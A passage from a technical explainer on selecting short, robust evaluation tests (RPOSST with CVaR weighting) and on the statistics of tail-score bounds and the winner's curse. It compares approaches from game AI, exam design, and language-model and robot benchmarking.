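The weights in round 4 are almost exactly the best ones, but in round 5 they overshoot again. Because the last round is not always the best, a program needs a way to choose which round's weights to use.

### One fixed test or a new draw each time

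In these steps the adversary sees which cases are in the short test before it picks the pairs. Morrill and colleagues call this the *sequential* version. Randomising over sets of cases does not help against such an adversary, so the program returns one set with one list of weights, and every future policy is evaluated on the same test.

The *simultaneous* version follows Chen and Bowling's game more directly. The adversary has to choose pairs without knowing which set is in use, and the program returns a probability distribution over sets. The developer then draws a new set from it for each policy. This randomization can lower the expected error, because the adversary's one choice of pairs has to produce high error for many sets at once.

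A lottery may test two policies on different cases. In the example with room for one case, the best lottery uses c2 two thirds of the time and c3 one third of the time. Its expected error is 0.167 for both P and Q, compared with a largest error of 0.2 for c2 alone. But when P is tested on c3, it scores 0.4, which is less than Q scores on either case. The developer would therefore deploy Q, the worse policy, a third of the time, but would always choose P with a fixed test on c2. Morrill and colleagues prefer the sequential version because its scores are comparable between policies and easy to reproduce.

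### Choosing the set, and what the guarantees say

After the rounds, every set of m cases has its own weights, and the program has to choose one set. It can only estimate each set's score under k-of-N sampling, so Morrill and colleagues use *Successive Rejects*, an algorithm for finding the best of several options from noisy samples. It samples the remaining options equally, drops the one with the worst average, and repeats until one is left.

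Their guarantee for the sampled version has three ways to fail. The draws during learning may be unlucky, with probability p. The program stops at a random round, which may be a bad one, with probability q. Successive Rejects may pick the wrong set, with probability α. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − α), the k-of-N error of the returned test is within ε/q of the lowest possible, where

ε is of order √(m/T₁) + √(log(1/p)/T₁)

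and T₁ is the maximum number of rounds. The probability α shrinks exponentially with the number of samples that Successive Rejects takes, but the rate depends on how many sets there are and how close their scores are. A pool of 46 cases has 1,035 possible pairs. Suppose every other pair is worse than the best by a tenth of the range that the bound allows for losses. The bound then requires about 12 million samples for a 95% chance of picking the best pair. Each sample needs only look-ups in the matrix and no new races, but the figure shows how costly a guarantee from noisy comparisons can be.

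The CVaR version computes its scores exactly from a finite list of pairs, so it needs neither sampling nor Successive Rejects. After T rounds, the CVaR of the returned test's error is certain to be within

2G √(m/T)

of the lowest possible, where G limits how fast the error can change with the weights. If results lie between 0 and 1, G is at most 1. For a test of two cases and 500 rounds, the bound is 0.126, which is fairly loose for scores on that scale. In the worked example the bound after four rounds is 1.41, larger than any possible error, although the weights had already come within 0.001 of the best result.

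The number of sets doesn't appear in this bound because each set learns its weights separately. But computing time grows with the number of sets, since every round updates all of them. A pool of 46 cases has 1,035 sets of two, 15,180 sets of three and about 1.4 million sets of five. Morrill and colleagues report that 500 rounds on the Gran Turismo data took about 90 seconds on a 16-core machine. For larger tests, a developer can run RPOSST in stages, keeping the cases from earlier stages and adding a few more each time. This saves a great deal of computation, but it can lock in an early choice, such as the middle opponent in the five-policy example.

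### From accurate scores to a good choice

A developer cares about the short test's errors because they can lead to deploying the wrong policy. Suppose that every candidate's short score is within ε of its full score. Let a be the candidate with the highest short score and b the one with the highest full score. Then

full(a) ≥ short(a) − ε ≥ short(b) − ε ≥ full(b) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because the scores are accurate to within ε, and the middle step holds because a has the highest short score. The developer therefore loses at most 2ε by using the short test. If the best candidate leads all the others by more than 2ε on the full test, it will also have the highest short score.

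The pair c1 and c3 has an ε of 0.078. P leads Q by 0.2 on the full test, which is more than 2ε = 0.156, so P must also come out ahead on the pair. With c3 alone, ε is 0.3 and Q comes out ahead. Choosing Q gives up 0.2 on the full test, well within the bound of 2ε = 0.6, but that bound would also have allowed choosing R.

The developer can rank candidates correctly without accurate scores. If a short test scored every candidate 0.3 too low, the ranking would still be correct. The best pair in the example scores both P and Q 0.078 too low, so the gap between them is still exactly 0.2. RPOSST still penalises shared errors like these because it is designed to reproduce the scores, not just the ranking.

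A low average error would not support the same argument, because picking the highest short score favours candidates that the test overrates. If a test scored 99 candidates correctly and one 0.5 too high, its average error would be only 0.005, but the overrated candidate might well come first.

CVaR lies between the average error and the largest error, so it limits ε only indirectly. Suppose each listed pair has a probability p smaller than η. The pair with the largest error then makes up a share p/η of the tail, so

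largest error ≤ (η/p) × CVaR of the error

With 37 tuning policies and four target distributions, there are 148 equally likely pairs. At η = 0.01, the largest error is at most 1.48 times the CVaR. At η = 0.2, it could be almost 30 times the CVaR, so the bound is too weak to be useful. A developer who wants the 2ε guarantee should therefore choose a small η or minimise the largest error directly.

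### Do future policies resemble the old ones?

So far, ε describes the test's errors only on tuning policies, but the developer will use the test on policies that don't exist yet. Morrill and colleagues extend the guarantee to new policies by assuming that the tuning policies *cover* them, meaning that every future policy is a mixture of tuning policies.

A mixture is a blend of policies, like the earlier blends of A, B and C. Its short score and full score are weighted averages of its members' scores, with the same weights, so its error can't be larger than the largest error among its members. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* to choose a few traffic scenarios for testing a vehicle. They minimise the largest error over all mixtures of four simulated drivers, which requires checking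 only the four drivers themselves.

The assumption is very demanding if taken literally. In any single case, a mixture can't do better than the best tuning policy or worse than the worst one. Developers keep training because they hope to beat their existing policies, and a new policy that beats all of them in even one case is not a mixture of them.

New weaknesses are more dangerous because the short test can miss them. Suppose a later training run in the worked example produces policy S, which scores 0.9 in c1, 0 in c2 and 0.5 in c3. No tuning policy scored below 0.2 in c2, so S is not a mixture of the tuning policies. Its full score is 0.467, lower than P's and Q's. But the short test leaves out c2, so S scores 0.678 on it, ahead of P at 0.622. The developer would then deploy S, even though it fails completely in a third of the pool. Policies like S become more likely if the team trains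 for the short test, because nothing then checks the cases it leaves out.

The short test's error is still limited when a new policy is only close to a mixture. If the policy's results are within δ of some mixture's in every case, its short score and its full score each differ from the mixture's by at most δ. Since the mixture's error is at most ε, the new policy's error is at most ε + 2δ, and the most that the developer can lose by using the short test rises from 2ε to 2ε + 4δ. However, nobody can measure δ from the short test alone, because it also depends on the policy's results in the omitted cases.

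Li and colleagues derive similar extra terms and include an experiment in which the assumption fails. Their four simulated drivers crashed in between 4.6 and 49 of every 10,000 encounters with a car cutting in ahead of them. The vehicle under test crashed in 3, fewer than any mixture of the four drivers could. With five scenarios, their method's average error was 11.1 crashes per 10,000, compared with 37.4 for scenarios spread evenly over the range of conditions and 107 for scenarios drawn at their natural frequency. The error was still more than three times the true crash rate. A follow-up, *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024), trains a neural network to identify similar scenarios and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods.

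Language-model benchmarks provide broader evidence. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a full score from a few questions, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one set-up, the new models came from the same group as the old ones; in the other, the old models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when the methods used 50 questions.

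| Method | New models similar to old | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Representative questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Statistical model from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |

The regression method, which learns a formula for the full score from the old models, was the most accurate on new models similar to the old ones, but far worse than random questions on stronger models. RPOSST was not tested, but the most similar method in the comparison, a weighted average of representative questions, got only slightly worse on stronger models. A weighted average of real results is less prone to large errors than a fitted formula. However, it was no more accurate than random questions in this comparison, even when the new models were similar to the old ones.

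Careful selection can still help RPOSST, which keeps two or three cases instead of 50, because a random pair of opponents could easily be two that every good policy beats. But the comparison suggests that a developer who can run 50 cases has much less to gain from choosing them carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that random selection beat every other method when they gave it twice as many questions, even for similar models.

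Morrill and colleagues suggest choosing tuning policies that are extreme in some way, or that come from the same kind of training as the future candidates, such as copies saved at different stages. Including both skilled and unskilled policies widens the range of results that mixtures can cover. A developer can also look for new candidates that don't fit the pattern, which should probably take the full test. *ProEval* (2026) groups language models by their results on one benchmark and finds that results on another are hard to predict for models outside the main group. It would also help to run an ordinary-looking candidate on the full test occasionally, since policies like S can look normal on the few cases kept.

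### How exam designers solve a similar problem

Exam designers had been choosing short tests from large pools for decades before RPOSST. Adema, Boekkooi-Timminga and van der Linden, in *Achievement test construction using 0-1 linear programming*, describe the task as selecting questions from a bank to meet a list of specifications. Each question gets a variable that is 1 if it is in the test and 0 otherwise, and the program finds the best combination.

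Test designers usually judge questions with *item response theory*. In its standard form, each student has a single level of ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on that level and on features of the question, such as its difficulty. A question's *information* measures how precisely an answer to it reveals the student's ability. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) explains that a test's information is the sum of its questions' information if answers depend on each other only through ability. A designer can therefore judge each question by its own contribution.

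RPOSST's errors don't add up in this way. In the worked example, c2 is the best single case but isn't in the best pair, because c1 and c3 correct each other's errors. RPOSST also doesn't assume a single level of skill. In a race, driver X may usually beat Y, Y may beat Z and Z may beat X, so no single skill rating per driver predicts all three results. But this flexibility means RPOSST has to compare whole sets of cases.

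Adding cases one at a time causes a similar problem in educational testing. *IRT test assembly using genetic algorithms* (2004) notes that *greedy* methods, which pick questions in sequence, never remove a question after picking it. Such methods are fast but can't prove that their answer is the best. Exact methods from educational testing could also be useful for RPOSST. With a finite list of pairs and a given set of cases, minimising the CVaR of the error is a linear program. The program could also choose the set if it had a 0-or-1 variable for each case and allowed weight only on cases whose variable is 1. Standard solvers can often handle such programs without checking every combination, although their running time is hard to predict.

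Item response theory is now also used to test AI systems. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) chooses fixed sets of questions from safety benchmarks and checks them on models not used in the selection. It first discards questions on which the models' results barely differ. This makes sense for comparing existing models, but a future model may fail a question that every past model passed. RPOSST is open to the same risk, as the example of policy S shows.

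The two fields also protect against different kinds of uncertainty. According to *Uncertainties in the item parameter estimates and robust automated test assembly* (Veldkamp, Matteucci and de Jong, 2012), standard methods treat a question's estimated difficulty and other features as exact, so the resulting test may be less informative than it appears. Spaccapanico Proietti, Matteucci and colleagues (2024) address this in *Chance-Constrained Automated Test Assembly*. They repeatedly resample the data to estimate how much a test's information might vary, then search for the test with the most information at a chosen low percentile. This is VaR applied to information. Their search method isn't guaranteed to find the best test.

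von Davier (2026), in *Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems*, considers question banks that keep growing as AI writes new questions. Nobody yet knows how good the new questions are, so the proposed method tries out different complete tests and learns about the questions while students take them. RPOSST has no such step, and its pool stays fixed once the developer has filled the matrix.

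RPOSST accounts for uncertainty about who will take the test and how much each case should count, but not for chance variation in the matrix. Choosing the best of 1,035 pairs on win rates from only twenty races favours pairs whose errors look small partly by luck, so the ε RPOSST reports for its chosen test is likely too low.

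## How well did tests chosen this way work in experiments?

Morrill and colleagues introduced RPOSST in 2023 and tested it on a toy passing game, computer poker and Gran Turismo. No direct follow-up seems to have appeared since, so these experiments are still the main evidence on how well the method works.

### Hiding policies from the algorithm

Each experiment began with a table of every policy's results against every opponent. Morrill and colleagues hid the columns of 20%, 40% or 60% of the policies, which stood in for future candidates, and ran RPOSST on the rest to choose a test of one, two or three cases. They then measured the difference between each hidden policy's scores on the short test and on the full pool, using the same four weightings of the pool that RPOSST had used. For each setting, they made 100 random choices of hidden policies, running RPOSST for 500 rounds with η = 0.01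 each time.

For comparison, they built five simpler methods:

- *Minimax uniform* gives the chosen cases equal weights and picks the set whose largest error, over all tuning policies and weightings, is smallest.
- *Minimax over policies* does the same but doesn't guard against changes in the weighting.
- *Minimax over weightings* guards against changes in the weighting but averages the error over policies.
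- *Miniaverage uniform* averages over both.
- *Iterative minimax* adds cases one at a time and can pick the same case twice to give it more weight.

None of the five picks opponents at random, so the experiments don't show how much careful selection improves on random selection.

### What a level of 1% meant

If the entries are equally likely, a level of 1% takes into account more than the single worst entry only when the list has more than 100 entries. The list lengths below follow from the published settings, with 20% of the policies hidden except where noted.

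| Data | Policies | Entries on the list | What η = 0.01 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, 2012 | 12 | 40 | Worst entry only |
| Poker, 2017 | 15 | 48 | Worst entry only |
| Racing Arrows, large (96% hidden) | 500 | 80 | Worst entry only |
| Racing Arrows, small | 50 | 160 | Two worst, weighted 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Gran Turismo | 46 | 148 | Two worst, weighted 67.6% and 32.4% |

For poker and the large version of Racing Arrows, RPOSST therefore minimised the largest error, as minimax uniform does, so any advantage it had there must come from its freedom to set the weights. The Gran Turismo list also drops below 100 entries when 60% of the policies are hidden.

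Morrill and colleagues kept η at 0.01 throughout and didn't test the sampled k-of-N version. Their experiments can't show whether CVaR gives better tests than the plain worst case, or how well a more moderate level such as 0.2 would have worked.

### Racing Arrows

Racing Arrows, as Morrill and colleagues describe it, is a one-move game that imitates an attempt to overtake. A leader and a faster follower each secretly choose an angle between 0° and 180°. The leader blocks the follower and wins if the two angles are within 18° of each other. Otherwise, whoever gets further up the track wins. How far each player gets depends on their speed and how straight their chosen angle is. A policy in this game is a fixed angle.

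Even this simple game is hard to summarise with two opponents. A follower that aims straight ahead outruns every leader that doesn't block it. About a fifth of the leaders block it, so its full score is about 0.8 when all leaders are weighted equally. Its score in a test with two equally weighted leaders can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the error is at least about 0.2.

With 50 policies, a two-case test and 20% of the policies hidden, RPOSST and minimax uniform had much lower errors than the other four methods on the hardest cases. Equal weights worked quite well here, so learning the weights added little.

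The large version is closer to how a developer would use a short test. RPOSST was given only 20 policies in each role, and the other 480 were neither tuning policies nor opponents in the pool. RPOSST was almost always among the best methods. But 20 random angles cover most of the range, and a future racing policy can differ from its predecessors in many more ways than one angle can differ from another.

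### Poker

The poker data come from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which programs played Texas hold'em against each other. Twelve programs entered the 2012 event, which allowed only fixed bet sizes, and fifteen entered the 2017 event, which had no such limit. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers had each pair play the same cards twice, with seats swapped.

RPOSST's clearest advantage was on the 2017 data, where it did substantially better than the next-best method on the four hardest combinations of hidden policy and weighting. Morrill and colleagues attribute this to the weights it gives opponents. The other methods require equal weights, except iterative minimax, which can change them only by picking the same opponent again. In a two-opponent test, that leaves just one opponent. The evidence is thin, though, because three hidden policies and four weightings give only twelve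 combinations, and the four hardest could all involve the same policy.

On the 2012 data, RPOSST was one of several methods with similarly low errors.

### Gran Turismo

All the Gran Turismo races were on one track, Trial Mountain, and began with a side-by-side standing start. In the version scored by win rate, RPOSST again had noticeably lower errors than the other methods on the four hardest combinations, this time out of 36.

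In another version, both drivers got −1 if their cars touched. Morrill and colleagues left out the three built-in drivers, which avoid collisions so carefully that the rule wouldn't have changed their results. All six methods did about equally badly, with higher errors than in the win-rate version, possibly because a collision depends on both drivers, so a policy's record against two opponents is a poor guide to how often it will hit the others. Careful selection helped least in the version that penalised contact, which is discouraging for a developer who cares about clean driving.

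The hidden policies, which stood in for future ones, were also unusually easy cases. Of the 43 trained policies, 41 were copies saved at regular intervals from the later part of a single training run. A random 20% were hidden, so most hidden copies had a close neighbour among the tuning policies. Hiding the latest copies instead would have been a harder test, since short tests of language models often become less accurate when new models are stronger than old ones.

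Across all the games, guarding against the worst policy usually reduced errors more than guarding against the worst weighting. But the experiments evaluated the short tests only on weightings that RPOSST had already used, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a developer's priorities change unexpectedly. Longer tests and other proportions of hidden policies gave similar results, usually with smaller differences between the methods.

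### Why opponents 41 and 16?

In the win-rate version with 20% of the policies hidden, RPOSST chose the same two opponents, 41 and 16, in 90 of 100 runs. Opponent 41 is a competitive driver that wins about half its races, so it divides the policies roughly in half. Opponent 16 is weaker, but the worst policies still lose to it, while the best beat it almost every time.

The two results complement each other partly because their sampling errors differ. Over twenty races, the estimated win rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only 5 points if it is 95%. A strong policy's record against 16 is therefore more reliable, although 41 is the tougher opponent.

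Testing against the two opponents together identifies policies 1, 29 and 43 as the strongest, as does testing against all 46. Policy 1 is a built-in driver in an overpowered car, and the other two are trained policies.

RPOSST learned nearly equal weights in this experiment. Morrill and colleagues report average weights between 42% and 58% for every set of opponents it chose. Even so, being able to adjust the weights seems to have made its choice of opponents more consistent. Minimax uniform chose opponents 41 and 16 in 40 runs, but 34 and 9 in another 37. Miniaverage uniform was far less consistent, and its most common choice came up in only five runs.

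A consistent choice makes a test easier to reproduce, but it doesn't prove the test is good. For example, iterative minimax chose opponents 39 and 32 in 87 runs and had higher errors. All 100 runs also used the same race results, so if a few lucky races made 41 or 16 look more informative than they are, they affected every run.

Choosing the test took little computing in any of the games. A run took 90 seconds for Gran Turismo, about 10 seconds for poker and two minutes for Racing Arrows, so nearly all the computing goes into filling the result matrix.

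### Accurate scores and good choices

A developer wants to know how much worse the policy chosen with the short test is than the best one available. Morrill and colleagues measured errors in scores instead. The agreement on policies 1, 29 and 43 is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset, and RPOSST had already used most of the compared policies to choose the test. Their data would have allowed them to use the short test in each run to pick a winner from the hidden policies, then compare its full score with that of the true best.

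Work on language models shows that a short test can estimate scores less accurately than another and still be better at ranking models. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used published results from hundreds of models to measure the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a short test ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 12,000 questions, a selection method called Anchor Points had larger score errors than random selection, but it met the 80% standard for models with a smaller gap in accuracy.

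With ten questions, none of the methods could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With about 250, random questions did roughly as well as carefully selected ones. Among 32 models of the same size, about half of the pairs were at most 5 points apart, too close for a 25-question test to order reliably. Such a test could detect the gap in two thirds of the top model's comparisons, compared with one third for a model in the middle.

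*cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of AI agents that operate a computer, has a similar example. When each of seven models in turn was left out of the task selection, a subset of 26 tasks ranked the models perfectly, but its scores were off by 5.1 points. The error was 7.4 points with 25 tasks and 2.1 with 27, so a comparison of only seven models can depend heavily on small details of the test.

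### Does it matter which cases a short test keeps?

Recent studies differ on how much selection helps, partly because they select different things. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) proposes a 40-task version of its benchmark that needs 17% of the usual runs. On results not used to choose the tasks, this version put about 94% of pairs in the same order as the full benchmark, with an average score error of 3.3 points. Almost any balanced set of 40 tasks would have kept most of the order, but choosing carefully reduced the score error.

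In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) selected whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the table filled, and predicted a model's missing scores from the available ones. With five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error was 3.93 points, far lower than with five random ones. This somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks on the same data and counted the measured scores as having no error. In a stricter check, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models using data from older models and five randomly chosen scores for each new one. The median error was 4.83 points.

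Selection probably matters most when a test keeps only a few items, such as RPOSST's two or three opponents, because the quirks of individual items have little chance to average out.

Selection can also introduce a bias. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), one selection rule favoured MMLU questions that models tended to get right, so the short tests overstated accuracy by about 8 points on average. A bias shared by all the models may not change their ranking, but it would mislead a developer who requires a minimum score. One way to reduce the bias is to draw questions at random and then improve the estimate. Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from statistics that predicts a model's results on the questions it wasn't asked, then corrects the total using the prediction errors on the questions it was asked. With 50 questions, the method's average error on stronger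 models was 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for a random sample. Of the ten alternatives they tested, only this one beat random sampling on average in that setting.

In robotics, even collecting the full scores for comparison takes a lot of work. To check a method that predicts performance from fewer trials, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) needed people to run a robot arm through combinations of three table heights, three camera positions and 121 object positions, which makes up to 1,089 trials for a single task. *RoboRouter* (2026) avoids most of this work by grouping similar tasks and testing each new policy on one task per group. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same test cases but stops a comparison once the evidence is strong enough, which saves up to 70% of the trials.

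### Do newer methods use tail criteria?

Most of this work selects or judges short tests by their typical error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few large misses would dominate an average, but CVaR would count those misses. One method in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* adds whichever question most reduces the total uncertainty across all the models used for tuning, so it can leave one model poorly estimated if that improves the estimates for the rest. *MemRiskBench* (2026) calls its subsets "risk-preserving", but it scores them by rank correlation, coverage of different kinds of risk, and whether they identify the two weakest of five models.

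Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, report the largest error, although their method doesn't try to minimise it directly. They wanted to re-test coding agents after each update without running hundreds of tasks. Their method groups tasks by whether earlier versions of the agent solved them, then keeps the tasks on which the agent's behaviour was most typical of each group. With 5% or 10% of the tasks, the largest error was 4–11% lower than for a typical random draw from similar groups, and 38–46% lower than for an unlucky one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding an unlucky draw.

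*Certify the Decision, Not Every Score* (Sui and Tang, 2026) does use CVaR. Unlike RPOSST, its method applies CVaR to each candidate's own results. The program runs one candidate in one case at a time, rather than building a fixed short test, and tracks the highest and lowest CVaR each candidate could still have. It stops when the missing results can no longer change which candidates are best.

In the running example, suppose the developer wants the policy with the highest CVaR at η = 0.2 and knows only that results lie between 0 and 100. B has to run in all ten cases, because a 0 in any missing case would lower its CVaR from 55 to 35 or less. A and C need only two runs each. A's 10 in case 10 and any one of its other results limit its CVaR to at most 52.5, and C's 48 and 52 limit its CVaR to at most 50. So 14 of the 30 possible runs are enough to prove that B is best, although the developer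 wouldn't know in advance which 14 to choose.

Sui and Tang's program uses predictions to guess which runs will be most informative. A bad prediction can waste runs, but it can't change the final answer. On two public collections of algorithm results, the program found the exact top three after 20% of the possible evaluations on one and 45% on the other. Both were at most 18% more than the smallest number of evaluations that could have proved the answer.

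The proof assumes that each result is exact and lies within known limits. A win rate from twenty races is only an estimate, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the true win rates in Gran Turismo. The program also has to choose its runs again for each new batch of candidates, and it may test different candidates on different cases.

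## How far can a tail score from a limited number of tests be trusted?

The scores in the running example were exact because the developer had a result for every possible case and knew each case's probability. Usually a developer has only a random sample of the conditions a policy could meet, so the tail score depends on the few bad results that happen to be in the sample. At η = 0.01, for example, the tail score from a thousand tests is the average of only the ten worst results.

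Suppose a policy scores 0 in 0.5% of deployments and 100 in the rest. Failures make up half of its worst 1%, so its CVaR at η = 0.01 is 50. In 1,000 random tests, it will fail about five times on average. The estimated CVaR is the mean of the ten lowest scores, so each failure among them lowers it by 10 points. Three failures give an estimate of 70, and seven give 30. About a quarter of the time, the estimate will be at least 30 points from the true value.

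The plain average from the same tests has a standard error of 0.22 points, compared with 22 for CVaR, because each failure is averaged over 1,000 results instead of ten. Reducing CVaR's standard error to 5 points would take about 20,000 tests. The CVaR estimate is also biased slightly upward, like all k-of-N scores, but the random error here is far larger.

### A confidence bound for CVaR

Instead of a single estimate, a developer can calculate a *confidence bound*, a figure that the true CVaR will fall below only with some small probability δ. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound that is *distribution-free*, meaning that it holds whatever pattern the results follow. In most of their experiments it was significantly tighter than the best earlier one. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System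 Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give it in a simpler form for costs. For scores from n independent tests, the calculation goes like this:

1. Work out ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).
2. Fill a share ε of the distribution with the lowest possible score.
3. Fill the rest of the tail, η − ε, with the worst results from the tests.
4. Average the tail.

The value of ε comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of scoring below any given level exceeds the share of test results below that level by at most ε. The bound therefore allows for a share ε of outcomes that the tests missed, all of them as bad as possible.

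Take policy B at η = 0.2, and suppose that 1,000 random tests produce each of the ten cases exactly 100 times. The estimated CVaR is 55. For 95% confidence, ε is 0.0387, so the bound is

(0.0387 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.0613 × 70) / 0.2 = 41.5

A developer who requires an average of at least 45 in the worst fifth could not yet approve B, even though B comfortably meets that standard. If the proportions of results stayed the same, the developer would need about 1,835 tests to approve it.

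At η = 0.01, ε is larger than the whole tail after 1,000 tests, so the bound is 0 however well the policy did. It stays at 0 until the developer has run 14,979 tests. Even after 60,000 tests, half the tail consists of assumed zeros.

The bound is this loose partly because the inequality covers every possible score level at once. If the developer fixes one level in advance, an exact binomial calculation can give a much tighter bound. Suppose a policy scores 100 in all 1,000 tests. With 95% confidence, it scores below 100 in at most 0.3% of deployments. Those deployments make up at most three tenths of the worst 1%, so the policy's CVaR is at least 70. When failure is easy to define, a developer with few tests therefore learns more by counting failures than by using the general bound.

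Bounding a single percentile takes even fewer tests. The lowest score from 299 tests is a 95% confidence lower bound on the 1st percentile, even if the developer doesn't know how low scores can go. A lower bound on CVaR requires some limit on the tail, as Vincent and colleagues point out, because a disaster too rare to appear in the tests could otherwise lower CVaR by any amount. All these guarantees also assume that test conditions match deployment.

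### The candidate with the best tail score is partly the luckiest

Now suppose the developer has 24 candidates, all identical to the policy that fails 0.5% of the time, and runs 1,000 tests on each. The luckiest will fail only once or twice, and its estimated CVaR will be about 87 on average, although all 24 have a true CVaR of 50. Choosing by the plain average would also pick the luckiest, but that policy's estimated average would be only about 0.4 points too high.

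Statisticians call this the *winner's curse* or *optimizer's curse*. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes it as the disappointment to expect after choosing the best of several noisy estimates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the error in the winner's estimate from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. With 24 identical policies, the winner's estimate is 37 points too high, but none of them is a wrong choice. The error causes harm when the developer compares the 87 with a minimum standard.

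Confidence bounds have the same problem. If each of 24 bounds holds with 95% probability and the developer picks the candidate with the best bound, the chance that the chosen bound is correct can be as low as 0.95²⁴, or 29%. This worst case occurs when all the candidates are equally good, since a single overoptimistic bound is then enough to decide the choice. When one candidate is far better than the others, luck has little effect on the choice, and the chance stays close to 95%.

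Vincent and colleagues correct for this by raising the confidence of each bound until all the bounds hold together with the desired probability. For 24 candidates, each bound needs 99.8% confidence instead of 95%. Keeping ε the same then takes about twice as many tests per candidate, a modest increase for comparing 24 policies. The calculation assumes separate random tests for each candidate. If all candidates run on the same cases, a slightly stricter correction applies.

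One experiment tested this on 20 plans for a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain density and friction. It ran each plan 30 times, calculated an upper bound on the 70th percentile of the plan's cost, and picked the plan with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, only the corrected bounds met the target of 80% confidence.

Another remedy is to test the winner again on fresh cases and report only the new result, since good luck in the selection round doesn't carry over. The new result has to come from actual runs, not from a model's predictions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a fitted model is accurate on past data but has the wrong form, and the option it recommends is worthless. Splitting the data doesn't help there, because the model's error at that option comes from its form rather than from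 chance.

### Certifying a floor for a language model

StepCOPS, the method that Shihab and colleagues tested on 24 language-model configurations, combines fresh tests with a correction for the number of candidates. Its output is a configuration and a *floor*, a score that should be no higher than that configuration's true 10th percentile. It works as follows:

1. Run every candidate on 4,000 prompts and propose its 7.5th percentile as the floor.
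2. Run every candidate on 2,500 fresh prompts and count the scores below its floor.
3. Calculate how likely such a low count would be if the floor were too high.
4. Certify the floors for which this probability is small enough, allowing for the number of candidates.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest certified floor, or abstain if no certified floor reaches a preset minimum.

One candidate in the evaluation had a proposed floor of 62.4, and 209 of its 2,500 scores fell below it. If the floor were above the true 10th percentile, each score would have at least a 10% chance of falling below it, so the expected count would be at least 250. The chance of a count of 209 or lower would then be at most 0.29%.

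Whether 0.29% is small enough depends on the correction. The simplest, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted 5% by the 24 candidates and certifies a floor only if its probability is at most 0.21%, so it would reject the floor of 62.4. StepCOPS instead uses Sture Holm's 1979 method, which sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each success. The smallest must be at most 5%/24, the next at most 5%/23, and so on until one fails. The floor of 62.4 came tenth, where the threshold is 5%/15, or 0.33%, so it passed. It was the highest floor certified and determined the final choice.

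Relaxing the threshold doesn't weaken the guarantee. When the procedure reaches the first floor that is actually too high, every other floor that is too high is still among the remaining candidates, so the threshold at that step only has to allow for those candidates.

Shihab and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 500 times with new samples. They used 30,000 further prompts to approximate each candidate's true 10th percentile.

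| Selection rule | Average floor reported | True 10th percentile of the choice | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | none | 49.6 | 0% |
| Highest estimated 10th percentile | 62.6 | 60.7 | 0% |
| Exact bounds for all candidates | 60.9 | 63.6 | 0% |
| Proposed floors, Bonferroni | 60.9 | 64.1 | 5.6% |
| StepCOPS | 62.4 | 65.1 | 2.4% |

In the second row, the uncorrected estimate is 1.9 points too high on average because of the winner's curse. The floor for the configuration StepCOPS chose was valid in 96.4% of trials, against a target of 95%. Its floors were 1.5 points higher than those from the two simpler corrections. On average, its choice was within 0.6 points of the best 10th percentile in the pool. That last result was observed for these 24 candidates and may not hold for others, since the theorem guarantees only the floor.

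Using 500 fresh prompts instead of 2,500 lowered the average floor to 55.1, and StepCOPS abstained in 18.4% of trials. Using 5,000 raised the floor to 63.6 and reduced abstentions to 1%. Proposing a more ambitious floor, the 9th percentile, raised the average floor by only 0.6 points and made the method abstain five times as often.

The certificate covers a percentile, not CVaR. A configuration with a valid floor of 62.4 could still score 0 on a tenth of prompts, making its CVaR at η = 0.1 equal to 0. The floor does limit how low CVaR can be at η = 0.2, because at most half the scores in the worst fifth can be below 62.4 and none can be below 0, so CVaR is at least 31.2. That is a weak guarantee for a developer worried about a failure like A's 10.

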